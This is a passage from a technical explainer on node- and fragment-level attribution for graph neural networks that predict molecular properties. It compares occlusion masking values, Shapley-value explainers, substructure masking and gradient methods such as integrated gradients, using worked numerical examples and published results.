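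The inference that predictions become unreliable is the weakest step, because "unreliable" has two meanings. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) uses the sense of accuracy, warning that a network may not predict accurately on a subgraph outside the training distribution. Musiał and colleagues likewise advise caution about predictions for masked molecules. But a molecule with one blank atom has no measured solubility, so there is no correct value to compare the prediction with. Defenders of occlusion can reply that predictions on strange inputs still show how the model behaves.

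This reply works if the question is how the model responds to a particular substitution, but not if it is how the model arrived at its original prediction. Suppose the example network has an extra unit that adds 10 to the output whenever any feature is zero, and that real features are always at least 1. The unit never activates on real graphs, so it affects no real prediction and nothing in training removes it. Masking with zeros then changes the scores of A, B and C from 4, 3 and 6 to −6, −7 and −4. The new scores correctly describe the response to zeros, but the extra unit contributed nothing to the original output of 13.

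The objection therefore concerns what an analyst may infer from a score, and its strength depends on how much the masked output reflects mechanisms that real graphs also activate. Di Mauro and colleagues list three kinds of remedy that other researchers have proposed for evaluations: retraining the model on altered graphs, randomising the alterations and fine-tuning the model. Retraining and fine-tuning make the altered graphs more familiar, but they also change the model under study.

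Janisiów and colleagues also object that zeroed atoms leak information because the network still receives their bonds. They paired molecules that share a substructure, masked everything else and compared the predicted solubilities, which should match if masking hides the rest completely. Among pairs whose differing part attaches at one point, the average gap was 2.81 without masking, 2.08 with zeros and 1.68 with replacement fragments from CReM, a program that uses fragments already seen in the same chemical context. CReM produced valid molecules for only 88% of these pairs, so the averages cover somewhat different sets. Feature masking deliberately leaves the edges in place, so it should produce the gap that remains with zeros. That gap is a drawback only if the analyst wanted to remove the fragment's structure as well.

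### Zorro's test with random features

An analyst can check whether an explanation holds up under many masking values instead of looking for one good value. *ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) does this for explanations that consist of a set of nodes and features to keep. Researchers usually test such a set by replacing everything else with zeros, and they consider the explanation valid if the predicted class stays the same.

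Funke and colleagues show that it is fragile to check an explanation by setting the features of all omitted nodes to zero and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. Their example model adds up the features of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is at least zero. An explanation of a class 1 prediction that keeps no nodes counts as valid, because four zeros add up to zero and the model still predicts class 1. Setting just one node to −1 instead of zero makes the total negative and changes the class.

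Their alternative, RDT-Fidelity, takes its name from rate-distortion theory, the study of how much a signal can lose and still be useful. It fills the positions outside the explanation with random values and records how often the class survives:

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = P_Z\left[ \Phi(Y_S) = \Phi(X) \right], \qquad Y_S = X \odot M_S + Z \odot (1 - M_S)$$

In this formula, $\Phi$ gives the predicted class, $M_S$ has a 1 at each position that the explanation $S$ keeps and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies tables entry by entry. Each value in the replacement $Z$ is drawn from the same feature's values in the dataset. Funke and colleagues used 100 draws per explanation. Their explainer, Zorro, starts with an empty explanation and repeatedly adds the node or feature that raises the score most, until the score reaches a threshold such as 0.85 or 0.98.

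The two tests disagree in the worked example if the label is "active" for outputs above 8 and the explanation keeps only C. With zeros elsewhere, the output is 6, so the label changes and the explanation fails. If A and B instead take random values from 1, 2 and 3, the output is at least 11 and the explanation always passes. But an empty explanation, which keeps nothing, also passes in 26 of the 27 possible combinations, because almost any features from this range make the graph active. A high score should therefore be compared with the score of an empty explanation. In Funke and colleagues' experiments on three citation datasets and four architectures, empty explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.42.

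The off-distribution objection partly applies to this test too. Drawing from the data guarantees plausible values only for each feature separately, though Funke and colleagues present the guarantee as general. Drawing each position of a one-hot vector independently can produce an atom that is both carbon and oxygen, or one with no element. For molecules, it would be safer to draw whole feature vectors.

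### Experiments that vary the value

Few published experiments change only the masking value on a GNN and report how the node ranking changes. The closest ones either vary the value for another purpose or compare whole explainers.

Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, compared three masking values on molecules of up to 20 atoms from Mutagenicity, a dataset of compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations. For each value, they masked every combination of atoms in 30 molecules. The standard deviation of the output across these combinations averaged 0.20 with the graph mean, 0.24 with zeros and 6.45 with ones. The features encode atom types, so a vector of ones describes an atom that is every element at once, which may explain the extreme outputs.

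Heidari and Rabusseau's fast approximation had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.976 with the exact node scores under all three masking values. They conclude that node scores are robust to the masking value, but each comparison used the same value for both the approximate and exact scores. The result therefore shows that the approximation works for each value, but not whether zeros and means rank the atoms similarly.

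Funke and colleagues scored the same explanations with a fixed masking value and with random ones. The ranking of GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer reversed in 3 of the 12 combinations of dataset and architecture. On the Cora dataset with a summing network, GNNExplainer scored 0.83 and PGM-Explainer 0.64 under the fixed value, but under random values GNNExplainer scored 0.52 and PGM-Explainer 0.60.

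Janisiów and colleagues found similar reversals on molecules. They masked the 10% of atoms that an explainer ranked highest for raising or lowering a prediction, and counted how often the prediction moved in the expected direction. Masking random atoms would succeed about half the time. The table gives the average success rates for a model that predicts whether a compound inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down drugs.

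| Explainer | Zeros | CReM fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 72% |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 63% | 53% |
| GNNExplainer | 58% | 59% |

Integrated gradients ranked first under masking with zeros but third under CReM, behind GNNExplainer. On two of the other four datasets, it also beat GNNExplainer under zeros and lost to it under CReM. This may be because integrated gradients usually measures change from a baseline of zeros, so a test with zeros largely repeats the method's own comparison. Results varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 13 to 35 percentage points in this table. CReM also replaces bonds, and whole rings if any atom in them is influential, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the masking value from the effect of changing the structure.

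### Checking sensitivity to the value

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend that researchers report exactly how they perturb a graph, and try alternatives when the scientific question does not determine which perturbation to use. The same advice applies to masking values, and an analyst can follow it in six steps.

1. State the comparison in words, such as "this atom against a typical atom in the dataset", and choose two or three values that fit it. Check what each value means after preprocessing, separately for each type of feature.
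2. Fix the output before masking anything. For a classifier, this means keeping the score of the originally predicted class even if masking changes the prediction.
3. Score every node under every value. With $n$ nodes, $k$ fixed values and $m$ samples per node, this takes $1 + n(k + m)$ runs. A 30-atom molecule with two fixed values and 50 samples needs 1,561. For sampled values, report the standard error along with the average.
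4. Compare the masked outputs with the outputs on real graphs. A value that pushes them far outside the usual range, as ones may have done on Mutagenicity, is a poor basis for explaining an ordinary prediction.
5. Compare the signs of the scores, the ranking by signed score and the ranking by size. In the worked example, zero and the mean agree perfectly on the signed ranking, but the rank correlation by size is −0.5 and B changes sign.
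6. Report the nodes whose sign and approximate rank hold under every value that passed step 4. For the others, give each score with its masking value. Averaging a +3 and a −3 to zero would suggest that B has no influence, when both comparisons show that it does.

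## Masking nodes in groups

A node can score zero under every masking value and still matter, because other nodes make up for its loss. Masking one node at a time cannot reveal this, since the others stay intact. An analyst needs a group mask, which masks several nodes at once and scores them together.

### Redundancy and joint action

Suppose the example network has a final step that caps its output at 8, much as a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1. The original graph gives a sum of 13, so the output is 8. Masking A with zero lowers the sum to 9 and masking B lowers it to 10, but the output stays at 8 both times. Masking C lowers both the sum and the output to 7. The occlusion scores of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 1. They add up to 1, although masking all three nodes together lowers the output by 8.

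These scores suggest that the network ignores A and B. But masking both lowers the sum to 6, and the output falls by 2. The interaction between two nodes is the effect of masking them together minus the sum of their single effects:

$$I(A,B) = \text{Occ}(\{A,B\}) - \text{Occ}(A) - \text{Occ}(B) = 2 - 0 - 0 = 2$$

| Masked pair | Output | Group effect | Sum of single effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
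| A and B | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A positive interaction means that the nodes are redundant, with each partly making up for the loss of the other, while a negative one means that they act jointly. Suppose the final step instead returns only the part of the sum above 10, so the output is 3. Masking any single node brings the sum to 10 or less and the output to zero, so each node scores 3. The scores now add up to 9, three times the output, because the output depends on all three nodes and occlusion assigns its full value to each. Masking A and B together also lowers the output by 3, so their interaction is 3 − 6 = −3.

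Some researchers use the opposite sign. Muschalik and colleagues start from a masked graph and measure what happens when nodes return. If $g(S)$ is the output when only the nodes in $S$ keep their features, the interaction of A and B in the presence of a set $T$ is

$$\Delta_{AB}(T) = g(T \cup \{A,B\}) - g(T \cup \{A\}) - g(T \cup \{B\}) + g(T)$$

Here a negative value indicates redundancy. In the capped network, the value is 8 − 8 − 8 + 6 = −2 when C is present and 7 − 4 − 3 + 0 = 0 when C is masked. A and B are redundant only when C keeps the sum near the cap, so the interaction between two nodes also depends on the rest of the graph.

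### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players, takes all these contexts into account. On a graph, the players are the nodes and the payoff is the network's output. The analyst starts with every node masked, restores the nodes one at a time and credits each node with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages the credit over all possible orders (six for the capped network).

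| Order of restoring | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 2.33 | 1.83 | 3.83 |

The averages add up to 8, the full output. Single-node occlusion uses only the orders in which a node comes last, where A and B gain 0 and C gains 1. The general formula weights each set $S$ by the share of orders in which exactly those nodes come before $v$:

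$$\phi_v = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{v\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[g(S \cup \{v\}) - g(S)\bigr]$$

Shapley values are the only scores with these four properties. The scores add up to the difference between the full output and the fully masked output. Two nodes that always have the same effect get equal scores. A node that never changes the output gets zero. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each node's score is the sum of its scores in those two models. In the network that needs all three nodes, each node gets 1, which gives the correct total of 3. In the original linear network, the Shapley values equal the occlusion scores of 4, 3 and 6 because no nodes interact.

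However, a Shapley value does not show whether a node's contribution is redundant. A's 2.33 could equally come from a linear network in which A always adds that amount. The calculation also relies on heavily masked graphs, since on average half of the other nodes are still masked when a node is unmasked. This makes the off-distribution objection stronger than it is for masking one node. The calculation also requires much more computation as graphs grow, because three nodes have only 8 possible sets but 20 nodes have about a million.

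Muschalik and colleagues, whose method scores every combination of atoms in far fewer runs, report interactions as well as node scores. For each group of atoms, they compute the contribution that no smaller part of the group can account for. Two of their examples show patterns that a list of node scores would miss. In a network trained to recognise benzene rings, the largest positive contribution in one 21-atom molecule came from the six ring carbons together. In a molecule that another network correctly labelled as mutagenic, the interactions within the nitro groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did alone.

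### Approximating Shapley values on graphs

*GraphSVX* estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple linear model to the network's responses. For a node-level prediction, it scores the other nodes and the target node's own features in four steps:

1. It discards nodes outside the target's receptive field, whose Shapley value must be zero, and features of the target that are close to their average.
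2. It chooses sets of nodes and features to keep, starting with sets that contain very few or nearly all of them.
3. It isolates the nodes left out, restoring shortest paths to distant nodes as described above, and uses average values for the features left out and for the extra nodes on those paths.
4. It runs the network on each altered graph and fits a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per node or feature. The coefficients are the scores.

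The regression gives most weight to very small and very large sets, where individual effects are easier to separate. With $M$ players, a set of size $s$ has a weight of

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{M\,s}\binom{M-1}{s}^{-1}$$

In the capped example, each set of one or two nodes has a weight of 1/3. If the regression uses all six of these sets and must match the outputs of 0 and 8 for the empty and full sets, it gives exactly 2.33, 1.83 and 3.83. On larger graphs, the regression uses only a sample of the sets. To limit the number of sets, *GraphSVX* varies the features with no other nodes present, and varies the nodes with all the features present. This misses interactions between a feature of the target and a neighbouring node.

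SubgraphX, the explainer in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, searches for the connected subgraph with the highest Shapley value. It finds candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts with the full graph, removes nodes one at a time and returns most often to the removals that have led to high scores. If a removal splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece. To score a candidate, SubgraphX treats it as one player and each surrounding node as another. It then draws 100 random sets of surrounding nodes and averages the change in the model's output when the candidate joins each set. SubgraphX sets the features of left-out nodes to zero but keeps their edges.

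GraphSVX and SubgraphX can therefore disagree even with unlimited computing time. In the uncapped example, SubgraphX's treatment of left-out nodes gives A, B and C Shapley values of 4, 3 and 6. Isolating the left-out nodes instead gives 1.5, 3.5 and 2, which moves B from last place to first. These values add up to 7 because the network still outputs 6 when all its nodes are isolated.

SubgraphX also saves time by drawing its sets only from nodes within $L$ edges of the candidate, where $L$ is the number of layers. Everything further away stays masked. This shortcut can miss interactions even if the readout and the steps after it are linear. Two nodes up to $2L$ edges apart can both influence the vector of a node between them, and a non-linear layer can make their effects on that vector depend on each other. If a step after the readout is non-linear, like the cap in the example, nodes at any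 distance can interact. A and C are two edges apart in a one-layer network, and they interact because the cap applies to their combined sum. With the shortcut, the three scores become 4, 1.83 and 5.5, which total 11.33 instead of 8. Muschalik and colleagues found interactions beyond the receptive field in a trained two-layer GCN with a non-linear readout. They warn that many Shapley-based explainers assume such interactions are negligible, although in their example the scores of single atoms and pairs were similar to those of a network with a linear readout.

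On 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule. Sampling from all the nodes took 865 seconds, and trying every set of nearby nodes took more than 10 hours. GNNExplainer took 16 seconds, but masking the parts it selected lowered the prediction by only 0.19 on average, compared with 0.55 for SubgraphX. Comparing the drops favours SubgraphX because it searches for subgraphs with a large effect on the output.

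### Substructure mask explanation

Chemists can also choose the groups in advance, using their own ways of dividing a molecule. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction*, introduced substructure mask explanation for this purpose. They cut each molecule in three ways:

- BRICS, a set of rules covering 16 types of bond, breaks a molecule where a chemist could plausibly assemble it from smaller parts.
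- Murcko decomposition separates the core of rings and linkers from the side chains.
- A list of 33 functional groups picks out small units such as hydroxyl and nitro groups.

Wu and colleagues used readout masking. Their readout multiplies each atom's final vector $h_v$ by a weight $\omega_v$ between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. To mask a substructure $S$, they leave its atoms out of the sum:

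$$\text{molecule vector} = \sum_{v \notin S} \omega_v h_v$$

Each weight depends only on the atom's own vector, so masking one atom does not change the weights of the others. The score is the prediction for the full molecule minus the prediction for the masked one. Wu and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starts. They applied the method to water solubility, mutagenicity, passage into the brain and blocking of hERG, a channel in heart cells.

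The mutagenicity model showed a weakness of masking one substructure at a time. Compound 3 contains three groups known to cause mutations: an aromatic nitro group, an aromatic amino group and a quinone. Masking the amino group changed the predicted probability by only 0.003, because the other two groups were enough to keep the prediction close to 1.

In two other compounds, the nitro and amino groups scored close to zero, while the benzene ring joining them scored highly. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that these groups are toxic only when attached to an aromatic ring, so masking either one leaves a toxic group behind, whereas masking the ring leaves none. The ring scored low in a third compound, which also contained an azide, a group that is toxic without the ring. A chemist reading the individual scores would have attributed the toxicity of the first two compounds to the ring and overlooked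 the groups attached to it.

Part of the problem probably comes from using probabilities. If masking a group lowers the logit (the score before it is converted to a probability) from 9 to 6, the probability falls by only about 0.002. Muschalik and colleagues avoid this by explaining the logit instead. But that does not help when the redundancy arises earlier in the network, for example if an internal unit only detected whether any toxic group was present.

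Wu and colleagues addressed this by masking random combinations of fragments and reporting those with the most positive and most negative effects. Masking combinations of BRICS fragments and Murcko substructures identified all the known toxic groups in the molecules they tested. They chose this method over Shapley values to save computation, and tried at most 100 combinations per molecule for each of the two cutting methods. Six fragments have 63 possible combinations and seven have 127, so the search can miss the most important combination in molecules with seven or more fragments.

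They also tested whether the scores could guide changes to a molecule. They averaged each functional group's score over the solubility dataset, then replaced a methyl group in one compound with 17 other groups in turn. The average scores and the predicted solubilities of the new molecules had a rank correlation of 0.882. Of the 14 replacements with a higher average score than methyl, 13 raised the predicted solubility, and two of the three with a lower score reduced it. This suggests that average scores can predict the model's response to an edit, at least for this compound. Because the same model produced both the scores and the predicted solubilities, the result isn't evidence that real solubilities would change in the same way.

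For hERG, Wu and colleagues compared the scores with published measurements. Carboxyl groups had an average score of −0.465, and adding one to a compound raised the concentration needed to block half of the channel's activity from 0.8 to 76.8 micromolar. Amide groups had a score of −0.069, and adding one instead raised the concentration to 17.1 micromolar. The group with the more negative score produced the larger improvement, but the team selected these examples, and adding acidic groups was already a standard way to reduce hERG blocking.

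Averages can also hide how much a fragment's effect depends on the rest of the molecule. When Wu and colleagues built new molecules entirely from fragments that had scored as non-toxic, the model still predicted that some were toxic. They point out that a fragment's score applies only to the molecule in which it was measured and can change sign in another.

### Ways of choosing the groups

Chemical fragments are easy to interpret, and chemists can often replace them in the laboratory. But the rules for cutting molecules into fragments do not depend on the model being explained. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may hide patterns a network has learned from artefacts in the data if those patterns do not match chemical units. If a network relied on half of one fragment and half of the next, each fragment would receive part of the credit, and neither score would reveal the pattern.

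For graphs without such rules, an analyst can use a clustering algorithm that groups nodes with many edges among them. In a payment network, this might group accounts that often trade with each other. The clusters depend on the algorithm's settings, and nodes in the same cluster do not necessarily play the same role in a prediction. A fraud detector might respond to the few payments between two clusters, and masking either cluster would interrupt those payments.

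Connected subgraphs chosen by search can more closely match what the model uses, but they exclude patterns made of separate parts. In the capped example, A and C have the largest group effect, 5, but no edge joins them. If each pair counts as a single player, the Shapley values are 6.5 for A and C, 6 for B and C, and 4.5 for A and B, so a search restricted to connected pairs would choose B and C. A connected subgraph can contain two toxic groups at opposite ends of a molecule only if it also includes the atoms between them. Connected subgraphs can also split chemical units. Wu and colleagues object that SubgraphX can separate the nitrogen of a nitro group from its oxygens, although chemists treat the group as a whole.

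A search over all subsets has none of these restrictions, but it usually takes too much computation and needs a limit on group size. If masking more nodes never raises the output, no group can have a larger effect than the whole graph, so the limit partly determines which group the search selects. When a search estimates scores by sampling, the candidate with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated by chance, so the analyst should score it again with new samples.

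### Patterns that cross group borders

If the capped example is split into one group containing A and B and another containing only C, the groups score 2 and 1. Neither score shows that masking A and C together lowers the output by 5. The analyst would find this only by trying a group that includes nodes from both.

This happens with real molecules too. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, 2026) examined molecules tested against BACE, an enzyme targeted in Alzheimer's research. The best-known binding feature of BACE inhibitors is a hydroxyethylamine unit, which occurred in 52% of the 148 test molecules. BRICS cut through it every time, so no explanation based on single BRICS fragments could identify the complete unit. BRICS worked better for inhibitors of PTR1, an enzyme of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, where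 it left the main binding feature whole in 88% of the molecules that contained it.

A group can also be too large. SEAL, the network designed by Musiał and colleagues, computes one contribution per fragment and predicts the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Its training penalises the weights on messages between fragments so that each contribution depends mainly on the fragment's own atoms. On a synthetic task, SEAL detected boron atoms perfectly, but its explanations scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that the relevant atoms always rank above the others. Four gradient methods, applied to a different network, scored 1.00. Musiał and colleagues attribute the gap to complex structures that their cutting rules could not divide well, so SEAL highlighted larger fragments instead of the boron alone.

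Penalising messages between fragments improved SEAL's explanations for phosphorus atoms, which are single-atom patterns. But for PAINS, substructures that often give false positives in laboratory tests, the explanations were best without the penalty. Musiał and colleagues suggest that recognising these structures requires information from distant parts of the molecule.

### Comparing groups of different sizes

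Larger groups tend to have larger effects because they contain more nodes. In the uncapped example, masking A and B together lowers the output by 7 and masking C lowers it by 6, so the pair ranks first. Dividing by the number of nodes gives 3.5 for the pair and 6 for C, which reverses the order. The total measures the effect of losing the whole group, while the score per node better shows where influence is concentrated.

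Wu and colleagues found that cyclohexyl groups reduced predicted solubility more than isopropyl groups, which reduced it more than methyl groups. This agrees with chemistry, since larger hydrocarbon groups make a molecule less soluble in water. But the three groups have six, three and one carbon atoms, so the order would be the same if every carbon contributed equally.

Park, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granular Rationale-Guided Molecular LLM for Property Prediction*, rank all three of Wu and colleagues' types of substructure together. They keep the five with the largest effects on a GNN's prediction and list them in the input to a language model. The ranking may not be fair, because a whole molecular core can be ranked against a single hydroxyl group and the same atoms can appear in several entries. Adding the list still improved the language model's predictions on most tasks.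 Its score for predicting BACE inhibitors rose from 77.9 to 82.6, on a scale where 50 is chance, although its score for HIV inhibitors fell from 73.2 to 72.0.

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner measured how much adjusting for fragment size changes the results. They computed atom scores for BACE with integrated gradients, added them up within each fragment and checked whether the top fragment contained a known binding feature. It did in 39.9% of molecules. When they divided each total by the number of atoms, the rate fell to 22.3%, close to the 19.1% expected from choosing fragments at random. With the absolute values of the atom scores, the rates were 42.6% for totals and 25.7% for averages.

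One way to allow for size is to compare each group with random connected groups with the same number of nodes. A six-atom ring that lowers a prediction by 0.3 is more notable if random six-atom pieces of the same molecule lower it by 0.05 than if they lower it by 0.28.

### Training on fragments instead of atoms

Lopes Almeida and Pöhner also tried making the groups part of the model's input. In their fragment-level graph encoding, each BRICS fragment is one node, so masking a node would mask the whole fragment. A node's features are the sum of its atoms' features, and an edge joins two fragments wherever BRICS cut a bond. For BACE, this reduced the average graph from 34.1 nodes to 7.2, so node occlusion would take about 8 runs per molecule instead of 35. However, the encoding requires a new model, so it cannot be used to explain a network already trained on atoms.

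The comparison of the two encodings covered four tasks and four architectures, using test molecules whose cores did not occur in the training data. The table gives the best average result for each encoding, where higher is better and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Measure | Atoms | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACE, active or inactive | Matthews correlation | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| BACE, strength of inhibition | Concordance correlation | 0.858 | 0.861 |
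| PTR1, strength of inhibition | Concordance correlation | 0.300 | 0.439 |
| Passage into the brain | Matthews correlation | 0.291 | 0.186 |

Fragments won 11 of the 16 comparisons between encodings. The PTR1 result is weak evidence, because the test set had only 25 molecules and every model had a larger squared error than a constant prediction.

The encoding did not help predict passage into the brain. Two architectures did slightly better with fragments, but the best atom-level model was clearly ahead. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner point out that this property depends on features of the whole molecule, such as how well it dissolves in fat, so no small set of fragments accounts for it. The top-ranked fragment had the expected polarity in 69% of molecules, compared with 50% by chance and 72% for the atom-level model. BRICS also found no bond to cut in 12.9% of the molecules, so the study had to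 exclude them.

Adding up atom features also discards how the atoms are arranged. Two fragments with the same atom features in different arrangements have the same sum, so the network cannot distinguish them and no explanation can show which arrangement mattered.

The explanations were not clearly better on the other targets. On BACE, the top fragment contained a known binding feature in 27.7% of molecules, above chance but within the range of 22.3% to 42.6% from different ways of adding up atom scores. The fragment model does avoid having to choose among those ways. On PTR1, all the approaches succeeded on the same 18 of 23 molecules, the most that the BRICS cuts allowed. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner then ignored the fragment borders and tested whether atoms in the BACE binding features scored higher than other atoms. The results were mostly close to chance for both encodings. The models may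 rely on other parts of the molecules, or the scores may not reflect what the models use.

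## Gradient-based maps and when they agree with occlusion

The atom scores that Lopes Almeida and Pöhner summed within fragments came from integrated gradients, a method that never masks atoms individually. Gradient-based methods use the network's derivatives to work out how the output responds to each feature. In a linear network, they can give the same node scores as occlusion, often with much less computation. In nonlinear networks, how closely the scores agree depends on where the analyst takes the derivatives along the path from the masked input to the real one.

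### From derivatives to a node score

The derivative of the output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. In the worked example, the output is 2A + 3B + 2C, so the derivatives for A, B and C are 2, 3 and 2. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives the derivatives for every feature of every node in one backward pass.

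A real node has many features, so it receives a whole vector of derivatives, which the analyst must reduce to one number. A saliency map uses the length of this vector:

$$\text{Sal}(v) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v} \right\rVert$$

Here $x_v$ is the feature vector of node $v$. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value and adds up the results:

$$\text{GI}(v) = \sum_k x_{v,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{v,k}}$$

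Suppose a node has features of 2 and 1, with derivatives of 3 and −4. Its saliency, the length of the gradient, is 5. Pope and colleagues set negative derivatives to zero before taking the length, which would give 3. Gradient times input gives 6 − 4 = 2, and in a linear network, masking both features with zero also lowers the output by 2. The signed sum is therefore the right choice for a comparison with node occlusion. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) adds up absolute values instead, which would give 10 because the two features no longer offset each other.

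The choice between saliency and gradient times input matters for one-hot features. If an atom is carbon, gradient times input keeps only the derivative for carbon, because all the other element features are zero. Saliency includes the derivatives for every element, so a carbon atom can score highly because the output would respond to an increase in its nitrogen feature.

### Gradient times input as an estimate of occlusion

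A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Expanding the output around the real features and setting node $v$'s features to zero gives

$$\text{Occ}(v) = x_v \cdot \nabla_v f(X) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_v^{\top} H_v\, x_v + \dots$$

where $\nabla_v f$ is the vector of derivatives for $v$ and $H_v$ holds the second derivatives. The first term is gradient times input. In a linear network all the later terms are zero, so the estimate is exact. In the uncapped example, gradient times input gives 4, 3 and 6, the same scores as masking with zero. For another masking value $b$, the analyst multiplies by $x_v - b$ instead of $x_v$. The graph mean of 2 then gives 0, −3 and 2, again matching occlusion.

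Many GNNs use ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. Such a network can be linear over limited ranges of its features, and the gradient-based estimate is then exact if masking a node does not switch any unit on or off. Masking replaces all of a node's features at once, and a change that large may well switch some units.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a general proof that, on a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion give the same scores with a zero baseline, and the scores of any set of features add up to the effect of masking that set. On a non-linear model, no method that assigns one number per feature can predict the effect of masking every set, because those numbers cannot represent interactions between features. Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, prove a similar result for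 integrated gradients on graphs. They say it holds for any GNN with a linear readout head, but their equation also requires the layers before the readout to be linear.

The same 2017 paper compares the sum of features' scores with the change in output when random sets of those features are masked, using image and text classifiers. Occlusion scores best predicted the effect of masking a few features, but they became less accurate as the sets grew, and integrated gradients was better for large sets. All the methods agreed on a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly.

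### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input fails when the output has levelled off. In the capped example, the sum of 13 is above the cap of 8, so a slight change to any feature does not affect the output. All three derivatives, and therefore all three scores, are zero, even though the network's output depends on its input. Sarpong and Commey list this problem, called gradient saturation, among the main failures of saliency and gradient times input.

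Integrated gradients avoids it by averaging the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline $B$ to the real features $X$:

$$\text{IG}(v) = \sum_k (x_{v,k} - b_{v,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{v,k}}\bigl(B + \alpha (X - B)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the path multiplies every feature in the capped example by $\alpha$, so the sum is $13\alpha$. It reaches the cap at $\alpha = 8/13$. Before that point the derivatives are 2, 3 and 2, and afterwards they are zero. Each score is therefore 8/13 of its value in the uncapped network:

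$$\text{IG}(A) = \tfrac{8}{13}\cdot 4 \approx 2.46, \qquad \text{IG}(B) = \tfrac{8}{13}\cdot 3 \approx 1.85, \qquad \text{IG}(C) = \tfrac{8}{13}\cdot 6 \approx 3.69$$

The scores add up to 8, which is the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. They always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

Occlusion with zero is also an average of derivatives, but along a path on which only one node changes:

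$$\text{Occ}(v) = x_v \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_v f(X_{v \leftarrow \alpha x_v})\, d\alpha$$

When C's feature rises from 0 to 3 and the others stay fixed, the sum rises from 7 to 13 and passes the cap after one sixth of the path. C's score is therefore 3 × 2 × 1/6 = 1, the same as its occlusion score. When A's feature changes, the sum never falls below 9, so the derivative is zero throughout and A's score is 0.

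Gradient times input thus measures the derivative at the real input, occlusion measures it while one node changes, and integrated gradients measures it while all the nodes change together. The table compares the three methods on the capped network and on the network that returns only the part of the sum above 10.

| Network | Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped, output 8 | Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
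| | Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Integrated gradients | 2.46 | 1.85 | 3.69 | 8 |
| | Shapley value | 2.33 | 1.83 | 3.83 | 8 |
| Part above 10, output 3 | Gradient times input | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| | Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 3 |
| | Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the second network, occlusion and the Shapley value each give the nodes equal scores because the output depends on all three. Integrated gradients still divides the output in the ratio 4 : 3 : 6, because it scales the feature values together and never removes them one at a time.

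Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. A single point halfway along the path falls below the cap in the first network, so it gives scores of 4, 3 and 6, which add up to 13 instead of 8. Ten evenly spaced points give 2.4, 1.8 and 3.6, for a total of 7.8. Comparing the total with the true difference in output is a simple check on whether there are enough points, but the individual scores can be wrong even when the total is right.

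Matuszek and colleagues observed saturation in networks that process real molecules. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each one detects a particular chemical pattern, and tried two readouts. The first readout levels off at 1 when the pattern is present. Saliency and gradient times input failed with this readout, but integrated gradients ranked all the pattern's atoms above all other atoms in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. The second readout takes a maximum, so when a pattern occurs several times, the gradient reaches only one copy. With this readout, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for only one network.

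Integrated gradients also made mistakes with the levelling readout. In one molecule, a carbon outside the pattern scored higher than the atoms of an amino group inside it, although changing the carbon's features alone never affected the output. To see how this can happen, suppose two features, A and B, are always 0 or 1 in real data, and the output is A × B + B, capped at 1. The output equals B, whatever A is. But if both features rise together from 0 to 1, A has a positive derivative until the output reaches the cap, at about $\alpha = 0.62$. Integrated gradients gives A a score of 0.19 and B a score of 0.81, while occlusion gives 0 and 1. The error comes from partial values such as 0.5, which never occur in the data. Matuszek and colleagues found this error in about 15% of molecules for one pattern and in only two molecules for another. They caution that hand-built networks cannot show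 how common the error is in trained ones.

### The cost of gradients

A backward pass usually takes about as much computation as one or two ordinary runs of the network. Saliency and gradient times input therefore need about two or three runs' worth of computation for a graph of any size, while node occlusion needs $N + 1$ runs.

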